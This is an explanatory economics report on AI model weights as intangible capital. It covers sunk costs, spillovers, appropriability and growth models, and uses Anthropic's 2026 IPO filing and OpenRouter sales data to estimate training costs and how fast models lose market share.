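# Model Weights as Intangible Capital: Spillovers and Who Captures the Returns

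## Intangible capital and model weights: the basic economics

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that its developer sets during training and that make up the working model when loaded onto suitable chips. The developer of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, spends a great deal of money to produce its weights. The result is a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, and each copy works exactly as well as the original. If nobody wants the model, its owner cannot recover the money by selling it, whereas the owner of a failed factory can sell the machines.

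Economists class assets like model weights as intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, designs, brands and research results. They count as capital because their makers give up something today in order to produce more later. According to a Richmond Fed book review, by at least one measure American investment in intangibles began to outpace investment in buildings and equipment by the mid-1990s. Most of the theory is decades older than language models, but it also applies to weights because it addresses who ends up with the money when one firm pays for something that others can copy.

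### Making weights and running them

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of nodes. Each node does a small calculation and passes the result to nodes in the next layer. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, describes a weight as the multiplier on one of these connections, which sets how much one node's result counts at the next. Weights and similar numbers called biases make up a model's parameters. To train the network, the developer feeds it large amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and compares its prediction of each next token with the token that follows. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this step over all the text. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 405 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the Llama file is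 roughly 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Training a model takes large numbers of chips, electricity, data and skilled staff. Besides the weights, the developer keeps data, methods, infrastructure and know-how that it carries from one model version to the next (a version is one fixed set of weights, released on a given date under a given name). This carried-forward capability is also intangible capital, but it sits largely in people and working routines. A rival generally has to hire someone to copy know-how, whereas a thief can copy weights in the time it takes to move a file.

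Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. To produce each token, chips must carry out a long series of multiplications with the weights, which uses power and keeps the chips from doing other work. A developer therefore pays a large cost before the first customer arrives and a small one with every use.

### Sunk costs, scalability, spillovers and synergies

Economists usually distinguish intangibles by four properties identified by Jonathan Haskel, of Imperial College London, and Stian Westlake, a British policy adviser, who wrote *Capitalism Without Capital*. They call these "the four S's", and Twentyman (2018) reports Haskel's brief definitions of them.

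An intangible investment is sunk, in Haskel's account, because the asset has little resale value once the firm has made it. This is a slightly unusual sense of the word, and the Richmond Fed reviewer pointed out that Haskel and Westlake have in mind assets that are worth something to one firm and little to others. A review of *Capitalism without Capital* gives the example of an airline that writes its own booking software, goes out of business and is unlikely to find a buyer for it. Weights fit this description imperfectly because they are not tailored to their owner, and any firm with the right chips could quickly run them. Their resale value is low for other reasons. A model that has failed in the market has usually failed because better ones exist, and a buyer can pay for access to those instead. A buyer also cannot easily check that the seller has kept no copy.

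An asset is scalable if it can serve many uses at once. Haskel's examples are a mobile app, a training manual and a design for a jet engine. Copies of one set of weights in separate data centres can likewise serve a student in Lima and a law firm in Oslo at the same time, without either use degrading the other.

A spillover is a benefit from one firm's investment that others receive without paying for it. For example, Haskel observes that Apple's iPhone also launched a sector of rival handsets and operating systems. Weights spill over in several ways. A model's answers reveal some of what it can do, and a rival can train its own model on a large collection of them, a practice known as distillation. Engineers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Some firms also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, whereas customers can use a closed model only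 through its owner's service.

Synergies are the extra value that intangibles gain when combined. Haskel's example is the microwave oven, which combined a defence contractor's microwave technology with a white-goods maker's knowledge of kitchens. Model weights earn nothing on their own. They become a product when someone combines them with a coding tool, a search index or a company's private records, and the firm that owns those assets may not be the one that trained the model.

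### Why markets produce too little knowledge

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow treated invention as the production of information. He concluded that competitive markets would supply too little of it because invention is risky, inventors can keep only part of what it yields, and information is indivisible. A firm needs the whole of a method whether it makes ten units with it or ten million.

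The risk that research fails is hard to shift to others. Insurance against failure would remove much of a firm's incentive to succeed, so nobody sells it. Arrow noted that a large firm with many projects can insure itself, but only imperfectly, and only if each project is small relative to the firm's revenue. Frontier training runs are often too large to meet that condition.

Keeping the returns is even harder. If the owner of a piece of information sells it openly, any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and undercut the seller. Patents and similar rights help only in part, since using information productively tends to reveal it and employees carry it from firm to firm. Buyers also face a paradox, because they cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying. Developers of closed models largely avoid this paradox by selling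 answers by the token, which lets customers judge the answers without receiving the weights. A developer that wanted to sell the weights, or the recipe behind them, would still face the paradox.

Arrow also argued that once information exists, it is best used when everyone can have it for no more than the cost of passing it on. People who cite him in support of stronger property rights tend to leave this out. A higher price keeps away some users who would have gained. Owners who capture the value of an invention therefore cause it to be underused, but without that return they have little reason to invent. Arrow saw no way for private markets to solve both problems at once, so he argued for government or other non-profit funding of research.

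He also compared the incentives of a protected monopolist with those of an inventor who licenses to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from $60 to $50. In the competitive industry, the price is $60 and firms sell 40 units, so the inventor can charge a royalty of $10 per unit and collect $400. A monopolist would have charged $80 before the invention, for a profit of $400, and would charge $75 afterwards, for a profit of $625. Its gain is only $225, because the new profit partly replaces profit it already had. Both private incentives are smaller than society's potential gain, which is $450 if the product sells at its new cost. By the same reasoning, an entrant with a better AI model has more to gain than the firm whose model it displaces.

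### Non-rivalry

Romer (1990), *Endogenous Technological Change*, made Arrow's indivisibility central to growth theory. Romer separated two attributes that earlier writers had often conflated. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A truck is both rival and excludable, while basic science is neither. Romer classed industrial designs, and technology generally, as non-rival but partly excludable. Whether a good is rival depends only on technology, but excludability also depends on law. Romer's example of excludability was computer code, which an owner can protect by encryption or a ban on copying. Owners of closed weights rely mainly on a cruder protection, keeping the file on their own machines.

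Romer contrasted a design with the ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Copying a design costs very little compared with creating it. Model weights are clearly like designs in this respect, though the skills of the staff who trained them are like the ability to add.

Output can be written as f(A, X), where A is the non-rival inputs (the design, or the weights) and X is the rival ones (factories and workers, or chips and power). A firm can double its output by doubling only X, because a second factory can use the same design. Romer imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive and makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. With two factories and 200 workers, it makes twice as much storage. If it also doubled the engineering and designed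 a 30-megabyte drive for the same production line, it would make three times as much. In symbols, f(A, 2X) = 2f(A, X), and f(2A, 2X) > 2f(A, X).

If competition drives the price down to the cost of making one more unit, revenue covers only the rival inputs, factories and labor, and the firm loses exactly what it spent on research for the design. Romer concluded that firms will pay for non-rival inputs like the design only if they can hold the price above marginal cost, which requires some market power. In his model, this markup lets firms recover the design cost, and free entry keeps them from earning more than that over time. He also found that larger markets bring faster growth, because firms can recover the same fixed cost from more buyers.

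### Who keeps the profit

The firms in Romer's model can charge a markup. Whether real firms can depends on appropriability, the extent to which an innovator can keep the returns from its innovation. David Teece's *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the standard treatment, sets out to explain why innovators often do badly while customers, imitators and suppliers do well. Teece argues that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets, which are whatever else is needed to earn money from the innovation, such as factories, distribution or customer relationships.

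Teece's argument, which he also laid out in a chapter titled *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, has three parts: the appropriability regime, the dominant design and complementary assets. The appropriability regime is the set of conditions, other than firm and market structure, that govern an innovator's ability to capture profits, chiefly the nature of the technology and how well legal protection works in practice. The dominant design is the form of product on which an industry eventually settles. When the regime is tight, an innovator can take its time and rent the complementary assets it lacks. When the regime is loose and the industry has settled on a design that many firms can make, the outcome depends on who controls the assets that remain scarce.

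Azoulay and his co-authors applied this framework to AI. They think patents, copyright and secrecy are unlikely to keep capable entrants out for long, but incumbents' control of complementary assets (they list six, including computing power and the capacity to serve models) will probably leave the market concentrated. They acknowledge that this is a forecast by analogy with earlier industries. Their analysis is useful because it separates the strength of a developer's market position from the contribution of its weights, which discussions of AI often merge. A developer may hold a strong position that owes very little to the weights.

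### Storage, copying and growth

Teece took ease of imitation as given. *The Economics of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) explains it by the need for storage. An intangible consists of information, which nobody can use in production without storing it on some medium, such as a document, a disk or a trained employee. Because a firm can duplicate the medium, it can use the same intangible in many places. Storage also makes it possible for other people to take the intangible. The paper's terms for these two consequences are non-rivalry in use and limited excludability.

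Intangible assets vary in how easily a firm can use them in many places at once and how easily competitors can copy them. Payroll software serves a whole company equally well, but a production method known only to experienced managers loses something each time they teach it to a new plant. The firm has some choice. It can leave the knowledge with a few trusted employees, which keeps it safe but makes it hard to expand, or write it down, which allows a larger business but gives imitators more to copy. An AI developer makes an extreme version of this choice every time it trains a model, because training puts a large part of what the company knows into a highly portable file.

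The 2022 article also explains that intangibles lose value through obsolescence rather than wear, when something better arrives or their owner stops investing in them. A set of model weights from three years ago gives the same answers today as on the day of its release, but market data show how quickly buyers move on.

*Intangible capital, non-rivalry, and growth* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which better copying technology is good for growth, since each idea goes further, but only up to a point. A number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, measures non-rivalry. A firm with a stock N of intangible capital spreads it over x lines of business, and each line gets N/x^(1 − ρ). For a firm with four lines, ρ = 0 means that each gets a quarter of the stock, as with machines. At ρ = 0.5 each gets half, and at ρ = 1 each gets all of it. Profits rise with x^ρ, so the easier copying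 is, the more a firm gains by spreading out.

Spreading out has a cost. The more lines a firm runs, the more people see how it works, and the faster imitators take lines away from it. The share of a project's value that its creator keeps is

θ = (r + ζg) / (r + ζg + γ),

where r is the interest rate, ζg (the labour share of output times the growth rate) is the pace at which rising wages eat into profits, and γ is the rate at which imitators take over lines. Suppose r + ζg comes to 10 percent a year. If imitators take 5 percent of the lines each year, the creator keeps two thirds of the value. If they take 20 percent, it keeps one third.

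Growth in the model equals the strength of spillovers, meaning how much existing projects give new ones to build on, multiplied by the labour put into starting projects. At ρ = 0 firms gain nothing from spreading out, so they stay as small as possible, nobody copies them, nothing spills over and growth is zero. As ρ rises, spillovers speed up sharply. When imitators have taken a tenth of a project's lines, they have a tenth of its knowledge at ρ = 0, about a third at ρ = 0.5, half at ρ = 0.7 and all of it at ρ = 1. New firms start from a higher base, and growth rises with ρ.

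But a higher ρ also increases the gain from spreading further, which encourages each firm to do so. This leads to more imitation, and the creator keeps a smaller share of a larger project. That is a sensible choice for a founder who has already started, but the smaller share makes an ordinary job look better to someone deciding whether to start a firm. Fewer people found firms, and beyond a certain point the loss of founders outweighs the gain from spillovers. In the paper's main example, growth peaks at a ρ of about 0.7 and then declines.

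In the model, when ρ rises from 0.70 to 0.72, growth jumps, peaks after about two years, returns to its original rate after about eleven, and keeps falling. An increase from 0.50 to 0.52, on the rising side of the curve, raises growth permanently. The peak near 0.7 depends on the chosen parameters, none of which comes from AI. If the risk of imitation climbs so steeply that firms stay small anyway, and spillovers are weak, the hump disappears and growth rises with ρ all the way to ρ = 1.

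*Intangible Capital, Firm Scope, and Growth* (Eberly, Crouzet and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, replaces the anonymous imitators with managers. A founder must teach managers the firm's methods in order to expand, and they can then take those methods to competing ventures. In this version, better copying technology raises profits, valuations and concentration, but it reduces the entry of new firms and may also reduce long-run growth. Stronger intellectual property protection can improve welfare and, more surprisingly, so can a tax on intangible investment. The tax finding is in tension with the usual reading of Arrow, that governments should subsidise research, and is a reason not to treat every shortfall in private returns as a case for more spending.

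Weights are close to ρ = 1. Copying the file from one data centre gives someone the entire model, while hiring away one engineer gives them only a fragment of what a laboratory knows. The least intuitive result in the 2022 article is that underinvestment can be worst for the most scalable intangibles. If the creator cannot exclude others, scalability greatly increases what society could gain but adds very little to what the creator receives.

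### A worked example

Suppose that training a model costs $500 million and that serving a million tokens costs $4 in chips and power. The average cost per million tokens is then $4 plus the training cost divided by the number of millions of tokens the developer sells.

| Tokens sold | Training cost per million tokens | Developer's average cost per million | Cost per million with a free copy |
|---|---|---|---|
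| 10 trillion | $50.00 | $54.00 | $4.00 |
| 100 trillion | $5.00 | $9.00 | $4.00 |
| 1,000 trillion | $0.50 | $4.50 | $4.00 |

A firm that holds a free copy of the weights pays $4 from its first customer on. Romer described a non-rival input as one with a high cost for the first unit and zero cost for later ones, and the copier avoids that first cost. At 10 trillion tokens, the developer cannot match the copier's price. At 1,000 trillion, the gap shrinks to 50 cents, which a better-known name or a more reliable service might well cover.

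The large developer is less safe than the last row suggests, because its average cost rises when it loses customers. Suppose a copier charges $4.25 and takes half the developer's customers. The developer now sells 500 trillion tokens, its average cost rises to $5, and at its old price of $4.50 it recovers only $250 million of the $500 million. If it raises its price to cover the difference, more customers leave. If it cuts its price to $4 to win them back, it recovers none of the $500 million.

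### The condition for investing

These considerations fit into one inequality. Let F be the cost of training. Let S be the total benefit that the model brings to everyone over its life, after the cost of serving it, and let a be the share of that benefit that the developer captures. The developer invests if

a × S ≥ F.

If a model's total benefit S is $3 billion and the cost F of developing it is $1 billion, the developer must capture at least a third of the benefit to break even. If it expects to capture only a quarter, it would take in $750 million and lose $250 million, so it does not train the model, although society would have been $2 billion better off with it. The break-even share is F/S, so a rise in S can make up for a fall in a, the share the developer captures. If free copying doubled S to $6 billion, the developer would need to capture only a sixth. Whether copying raises S enough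 to offset the fall in a is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between theft, distillation and voluntary release.

Risk raises the share of the value a developer must capture to break even. If the run has only an even chance of producing a model worth selling, the developer needs two thirds of the $3 billion when it succeeds to break even on average. Quick obsolescence lowers a, the share the developer captures. If a better model arrives after six months, the developer collects only six months of sales, even if the methods it discovered benefit others for years.

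In the inequality, everything the developer earns is a share of S, but a new model can also make money by drawing customers away from a rival's model that was nearly as good. Economists call this business stealing, since the rival's loss cancels the developer's gain. It can make a run profitable even when F is greater than S. Business stealing therefore tends to cause too much investment, while a low value of a tends to cause too little, and both can occur in the same market.

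### Chips as the limit on scale

Ordinary software comes close to Romer's ideal of a nonrival good. Once a company has written a payroll program, another user costs it next to nothing. Model weights are just as easy to copy, but a copy is useful only when someone runs it, and each run takes up chips that could have been doing something else. The file is scalable in the strict sense, but the service built on it can grow only as far as the supply of chips allows.

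Crouzet and colleagues assume in their 2022 model that a firm can rent as much physical capital as it wants at a constant cost. The $4 in the worked example rests on the same assumption, which fails when chips are scarce. A developer whose chips can serve only 20 trillion tokens over the life of the model cannot get its average cost below $29 per million, however many copies of the weights it makes. If it bids for more chips, it pushes up their price, and the chips it uses to serve customers are not available for training the next version.

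When chips are scarce, a firm with stolen or downloaded weights can take only as many customers as its chips can serve. The original developer keeps the rest, so the value of a stays higher than you would expect from how easy copying is. This protection comes from the scarcity of chips rather than from having trained the model. If customers want more tokens than all the chips can produce, the price rises above $4 for every seller, and the extra money goes to whoever holds the chips, whether or not they paid for the training.

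## The sunk cost of a frontier model: Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. Companies that do this must publish their accounts, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and an amendment of 2 November, which added third-quarter figures, give an unusually detailed view of a frontier developer's spending. They also help in estimating how much of that spending the company could recover.

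### What Anthropic earned and spent

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the filing. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion. The company's largest expense is compute and infrastructure, the chips and data centres it uses to train and run its models.

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
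|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating expenses | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025. Parekh put the figure at 48 cents for the second quarter of 2026, and it rose to 58 cents in the third. Anthropic attributed its return to a loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A $2.0 billion noncash charge for matching donations accounted for much of the rest.

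The compute figure covers more than answering customers' requests, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, so it does not separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of making a model. For 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Epoch relied on press reports of the company's internal figures and calls the result somewhat speculative.

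Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. This is far more than it has spent so far. According to Sacra, half falls due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. The $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 is slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. Customers have committed to much less, with $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value.

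### How a training run appears in the accounts

US accounting rules generally require a company to treat research and development as an expense in the period when it does the work. The company cannot capitalise the spending, which means recording it as an asset and spreading the cost over later years, as it would with a building. The rule dates from 1974 and was adopted mainly because nobody could reliably tell, when the money was spent, whether a project would ever pay off. Separate rules let companies capitalise some software costs once the uncertain part of the work is over. Frontier training fits that exception badly because a developer finds out how good a model is by training it.

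Anthropic's figures are consistent with the general rule of expensing training costs. Its compute expense for 2025 was roughly $7.4 billion, made up of $4.4 billion in the first nine months and about $3.0 billion in the fourth quarter, the latter estimated from Tully's figure of 67 cents of sales per dollar of compute. That total is more than Epoch's estimates for training and inference combined. If Anthropic had capitalised its training, the expense would have been closer to Epoch's $2.7 billion for inference. Capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, far too little to include the cost of training. Claude's weights, which customers pay to use, are therefore almost certainly missing from Anthropic's balance sheet.

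Anthropic records no value for its model weights on its balance sheet. A company that bought Anthropic would have to estimate the value of the technology it had acquired and list it among its assets, where the weights could be recorded at billions of dollars.

Immediate expensing also makes a growing developer look less profitable than its past models have been. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion training a model in one year. The next year, the model earns $2.5 billion after the cost of serving it, while the firm spends $4 billion training a successor. The firm reports a loss of $1.5 billion for the second year. If it instead charged each model's cost to the year in which the model sold, it would report a profit of $1.5 billion and list the successor as a $4 billion asset. This method shows the first model's profit, but it assumes that the successor will sell.

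### Where the development money goes

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses allow a comparison with Anthropic. The shares below are calculated from Epoch's figures for total expenses.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
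| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included with staff | 27% | 15% |

Research compute includes the final training run, which produces the weights that the company releases, and everything that leads up to it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how the money divides. They took the companies' reported research spending and compared it with the cost of training each published model, which they calculated as

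cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, and the factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. At 25 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips that can do about 10¹⁵ a second would take around 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million at $2 an hour.

By this method, final runs took 12.3 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 percent, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic data, and on models that the companies never released. These estimates are very uncertain. Denain and Wu had to guess the training cost of MiniMax's Hailuo video models, which they put between $5 million and $51 million, and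 MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent without those models. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Still, only a very large error would make the final run the main expense at any of the three companies.

Staff costs are harder to assess. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, when the cost of training compute was growing 2.4 times a year. The staff shares in the table are lower, but they are shares of everything the company spent, including inference and marketing, so the difference does not show a decline. None of these estimates isolates the cost of data. Part of that cost is already in research compute, since developers use models to generate training text, and payments for licences or human annotators presumably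 fall under other costs.

This breakdown matters for F, the training cost in the condition for investing. OpenAI's 2024 models cost $500 million if F is only the final run and ten times as much if it includes the experiments, although some of those experiments also served the 2025 models. Accountants call this a joint cost, and there is no correct way to divide it. A developer should count only the final run when deciding whether to start it, but has to count everything when deciding whether to be in the business at all.

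### What a developer can recover

When a model disappoints, its developer can't recover the chip-hours that went into it, but the chips are still usable. The developer can use them to serve an older model or train a new one, or it can rent them out. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. The high price that Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that anyone with spare chips could have rented them out quickly.

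Subletting would help Anthropic meet its commitments if only its own model failed. If demand for AI fell across the industry, every developer would want to sublet at the same time, and rents would drop just when Anthropic most needed the income.

The weights have little resale value, and the most likely buyer of a copy would be a competitor. The developer may still be able to train the model further or use its outputs to train a smaller one.

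Knowledge survives best. If the experiments were sound and only the final run went wrong, another attempt would cost about a tenth of the original research budget, judging by OpenAI's 2024 figures. Tools and cleaned data also carry over. But knowledge is also the part of the investment that leaks most easily to others. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost, so they expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

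### Financing an asset that cannot secure a loan

A bank that lends against a building can seize and sell it if the borrower stops paying. Weights make poor security for the same reasons they are hard to resell. A developer that cannot pay its debts also probably has models that customers no longer want, so the bank would be selling when demand is weak. And the people who know how to run and improve those models can resign when the bank takes over.

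Developers therefore turn to investors who share in the gains if the company succeeds. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, including $110.8 billion in the first half of that year, and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company had spent very little. That is right in net terms, since the gap between these totals implies that Anthropic had spent only about $9 billion more than customers had paid it since its founding. Most of the money was for future spending. In November Anthropic sold shares for another $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

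Some of the earlier money came through convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for nine months in which its operating loss was only $1.3 billion, mainly because these notes and similar instruments rose in value along with the company. Accounting rules count that rise, $94.3 billion, as a loss, although no cash left the company. The notes' value closely followed the value of the shares. Their holders were lending against a future stake in the company, so nobody had to value the model weights as collateral.

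Chips are easier to finance because their owner can take them back and lease them to another firm if the customer stops paying. Anthropic has committed to about $161 billion of five-year leases on systems built with Google's own AI chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom. Tully reports that Anthropic has also begun to buy chips for data centres that others operate, and that such equipment makes up around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. Buying uses more of Anthropic's own money at first, but it may let the company borrow against the machines. Anthropic had $14.8 billion of bank credit available at the end of September, though a bank has little reason to think about collateral when lending to a company with $131.9 billion in cash and investments.

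### Prices after the money is spent

Once a firm has trained a model, the cost of training should not affect the lowest price it will accept, because it has already spent that money whether or not it sells. Any price above the cost of serving the model leaves the firm better off than withdrawing it.

Suppose two developers each spend $500 million training similar models that cost $4 per million tokens to serve. Each expects to sell 250 trillion tokens at $6.50 per million, which would earn $625 million after serving costs and leave a profit of $125 million. But either one could cut its price to $6.40 and take the whole market, earning $1.2 billion after serving costs. The other has to match the cut or lose its customers, and then has the same incentive to undercut. By the time the price reaches $4.20, each earns only $50 million after serving costs and has lost $450 million including training.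 Neither wants to leave, because leaving would raise the loss to $500 million.

Real developers avoid the full slide in prices when their models differ, when customers find it hard to switch, or when neither has enough chips to serve the whole market. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show only a mild form of it. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That equals about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue, which still grew by 47 percent. Compute for training and serving together cost 58 cents per dollar of sales, so the company was charging well above the cost of serving.

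Anthropic's long chip contracts could change the price floor. A developer that rents chips by the hour saves the rent when it turns a customer away, but one that has to pay for the chips anyway saves only what it could have earned by using them for something else. If $3 of the $4 in the example pays for reserved chips that nobody wants to sublet, the firm gains from selling at any price above $1. In a shortage, the chips have other uses, so the floor stays near or above $4. In a glut, part of the cost of serving is also sunk, so the companies with the largest commitments would have the strongest reason to cut prices.

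### Training in the national accounts

Government statisticians treat the same spending differently. They calculate gross domestic product (GDP) using an international standard, the System of National Accounts. They subtract what a firm uses up in making its product as an intermediate input, but count spending on lasting assets, whether made or bought, as investment, which adds to GDP. The 2008 version of the standard began counting research and development as investment. A training run can therefore be an expense in Anthropic's books and an investment in the national statistics.

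On 10 June 2025, the UN Economic and Social Council adopted a new version of the System of National Accounts without a vote (*System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025). Strassner (2024), in *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, set out its main recommendations on behalf of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The new version lets countries report AI as a separate item within computer software. Data counts as a produced asset, in the same category as databases, if its owner uses it in production for more than a year. Statisticians value purchased assets at market prices and assets that a firm makes for its own use at the cost of making them.

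The cost rule will matter a great deal for weights, because developers of closed models make weights for their own use and do not sell them. Under this rule, two models that cost the same are valued the same, even if one wins half the market and nobody uses the other. The new definition of intellectual property also covers "intelligent systems" from which developers benefit because legal or other protection restricts the systems' use. Read literally, that describes closed weights much better than weights anyone may download.

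AI is difficult to find in existing statistics because it sits inside broader categories such as semiconductors, software, research and IT services, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) propose treating training as investment in "model capital", an intangible asset that improves later inference, and suggest that statistical agencies could give it its own category. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in his academic role. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI compute in the United States rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, counting chips at their rental price. They assume that research and training take about half of all compute, which would put investment in model capital at around $110 billion in 2025. That share is a guess based on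 anecdotal accounts, and they say better data on it would be very valuable.

Their adjustment for quality makes this capital harder to value. It relies on earlier research that found the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. A dollar of training therefore buys more each year, so new model capital grows faster than spending and old model capital becomes cheap to replace. A model that took $300 million of compute to train would take about $100 million to match a year later and $33 million the year after that. A statistician who valued the original weights at replacement cost would have to write off two thirds of the investment in the first year, even if every customer had stayed.

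## How fast a model loses its market value: the OpenRouter data

An old model's market value depends on what customers will still pay to use it, which replacement cost does not measure. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimated this value from the weekly sales of individual model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. The median frontier version lost half its share of the market's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and the paper estimated the loss over a full year at 96 percent. Weights do not wear out, so the whole loss is due to obsolescence.

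### Weekly sales on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer through a single connection. Most of its customers build applications on AI models. They pay the developer's list price per token plus a small fee, and can change models by editing one line of text. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model serves. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the weekly history from 437 copies of the site's pages in the Internet Archive, and used OpenRouter's data feed for the last 22 weeks. Traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

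The study uses prices, release dates and test scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation. Because Artificial Analysis rescales its overall index whenever it changes its tests, the study builds its own capability scale from the individual scores. It uses an item-response model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each test's properties together, so that models given different tests can share one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 is set at zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of capability across the models on sale.

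A version's revenue is its tokens multiplied by its price, and its revenue share is that revenue divided by the revenue of all paid versions. Token counts alone would be misleading because prices differ so much. For example, Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. The final data cover 358 versions from 41 developers over 138 weeks. In the median week, the ten largest versions accounted for 88 percent of the revenue.

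### Why depreciation is a falling share

National accountants measure depreciation by comparing the prices of old and new assets on the same date. In a booming town, a ten-year-old house may sell for more than it did when new, but for less than an identical new house next door. Depreciation is the gap between the two houses' prices, while the general rise in house prices is called revaluation. The growth of OpenRouter likewise raises the revenue of every version on sale. Dividing each version's revenue by the market's total revenue removes that growth and leaves the effect of age.

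Zhang and colleagues state their rates in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm of the share. A fall of x log points multiplies the share by e^(−x). Small changes in log points are almost the same as percentage changes, so a fall of 0.07 log points is about 7 percent. A fall of 1 log point leaves 37 percent of the original share, and a fall of 3.2 leaves 4 percent. Log points can be added over time, so a fall of 0.07 a week for ten weeks is a fall of 0.7, which roughly halves the share.

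### The first year of a version

Application builders need a few weeks to connect a new version to their products, so Zhang and colleagues measure the decline in its share from the fourth week. They call a version frontier if its capability at launch is in the top tenth of versions on sale. The median of the 62 frontier versions lost half its share after twelve weeks and three quarters after twenty. A regression on all 62 gives a slightly faster decline of 0.070 log points a week, which halves the share in ten weeks.

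Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Within four weeks of its successor's release that February, it had lost three quarters of that share, although its price never changed. GPT-4o is a more typical case: its share climbed to 18 percent, then fell in steps as rivals released new versions, to less than 1 percent a year after its launch.

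How fast a model loses its market value depends heavily on what people use it for. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play, while in translation it does not decline. Programming makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use, so the platform-wide rate mostly reflects coding.

A version could also lose share because the applications that rely on it lose users, even if none of them changes models. To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected usage data for 277 applications. Within an application, a frontier version's share fell by 0.056 log points a week, compared with 0.074 on the whole platform for the same versions and weeks. OpenRouter shows only each application's ten most-used models, so versions disappear from the data as they decline, and the true rate within applications is probably higher. Applications that relied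 on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, so differences in growth between applications explain none of the lost share.

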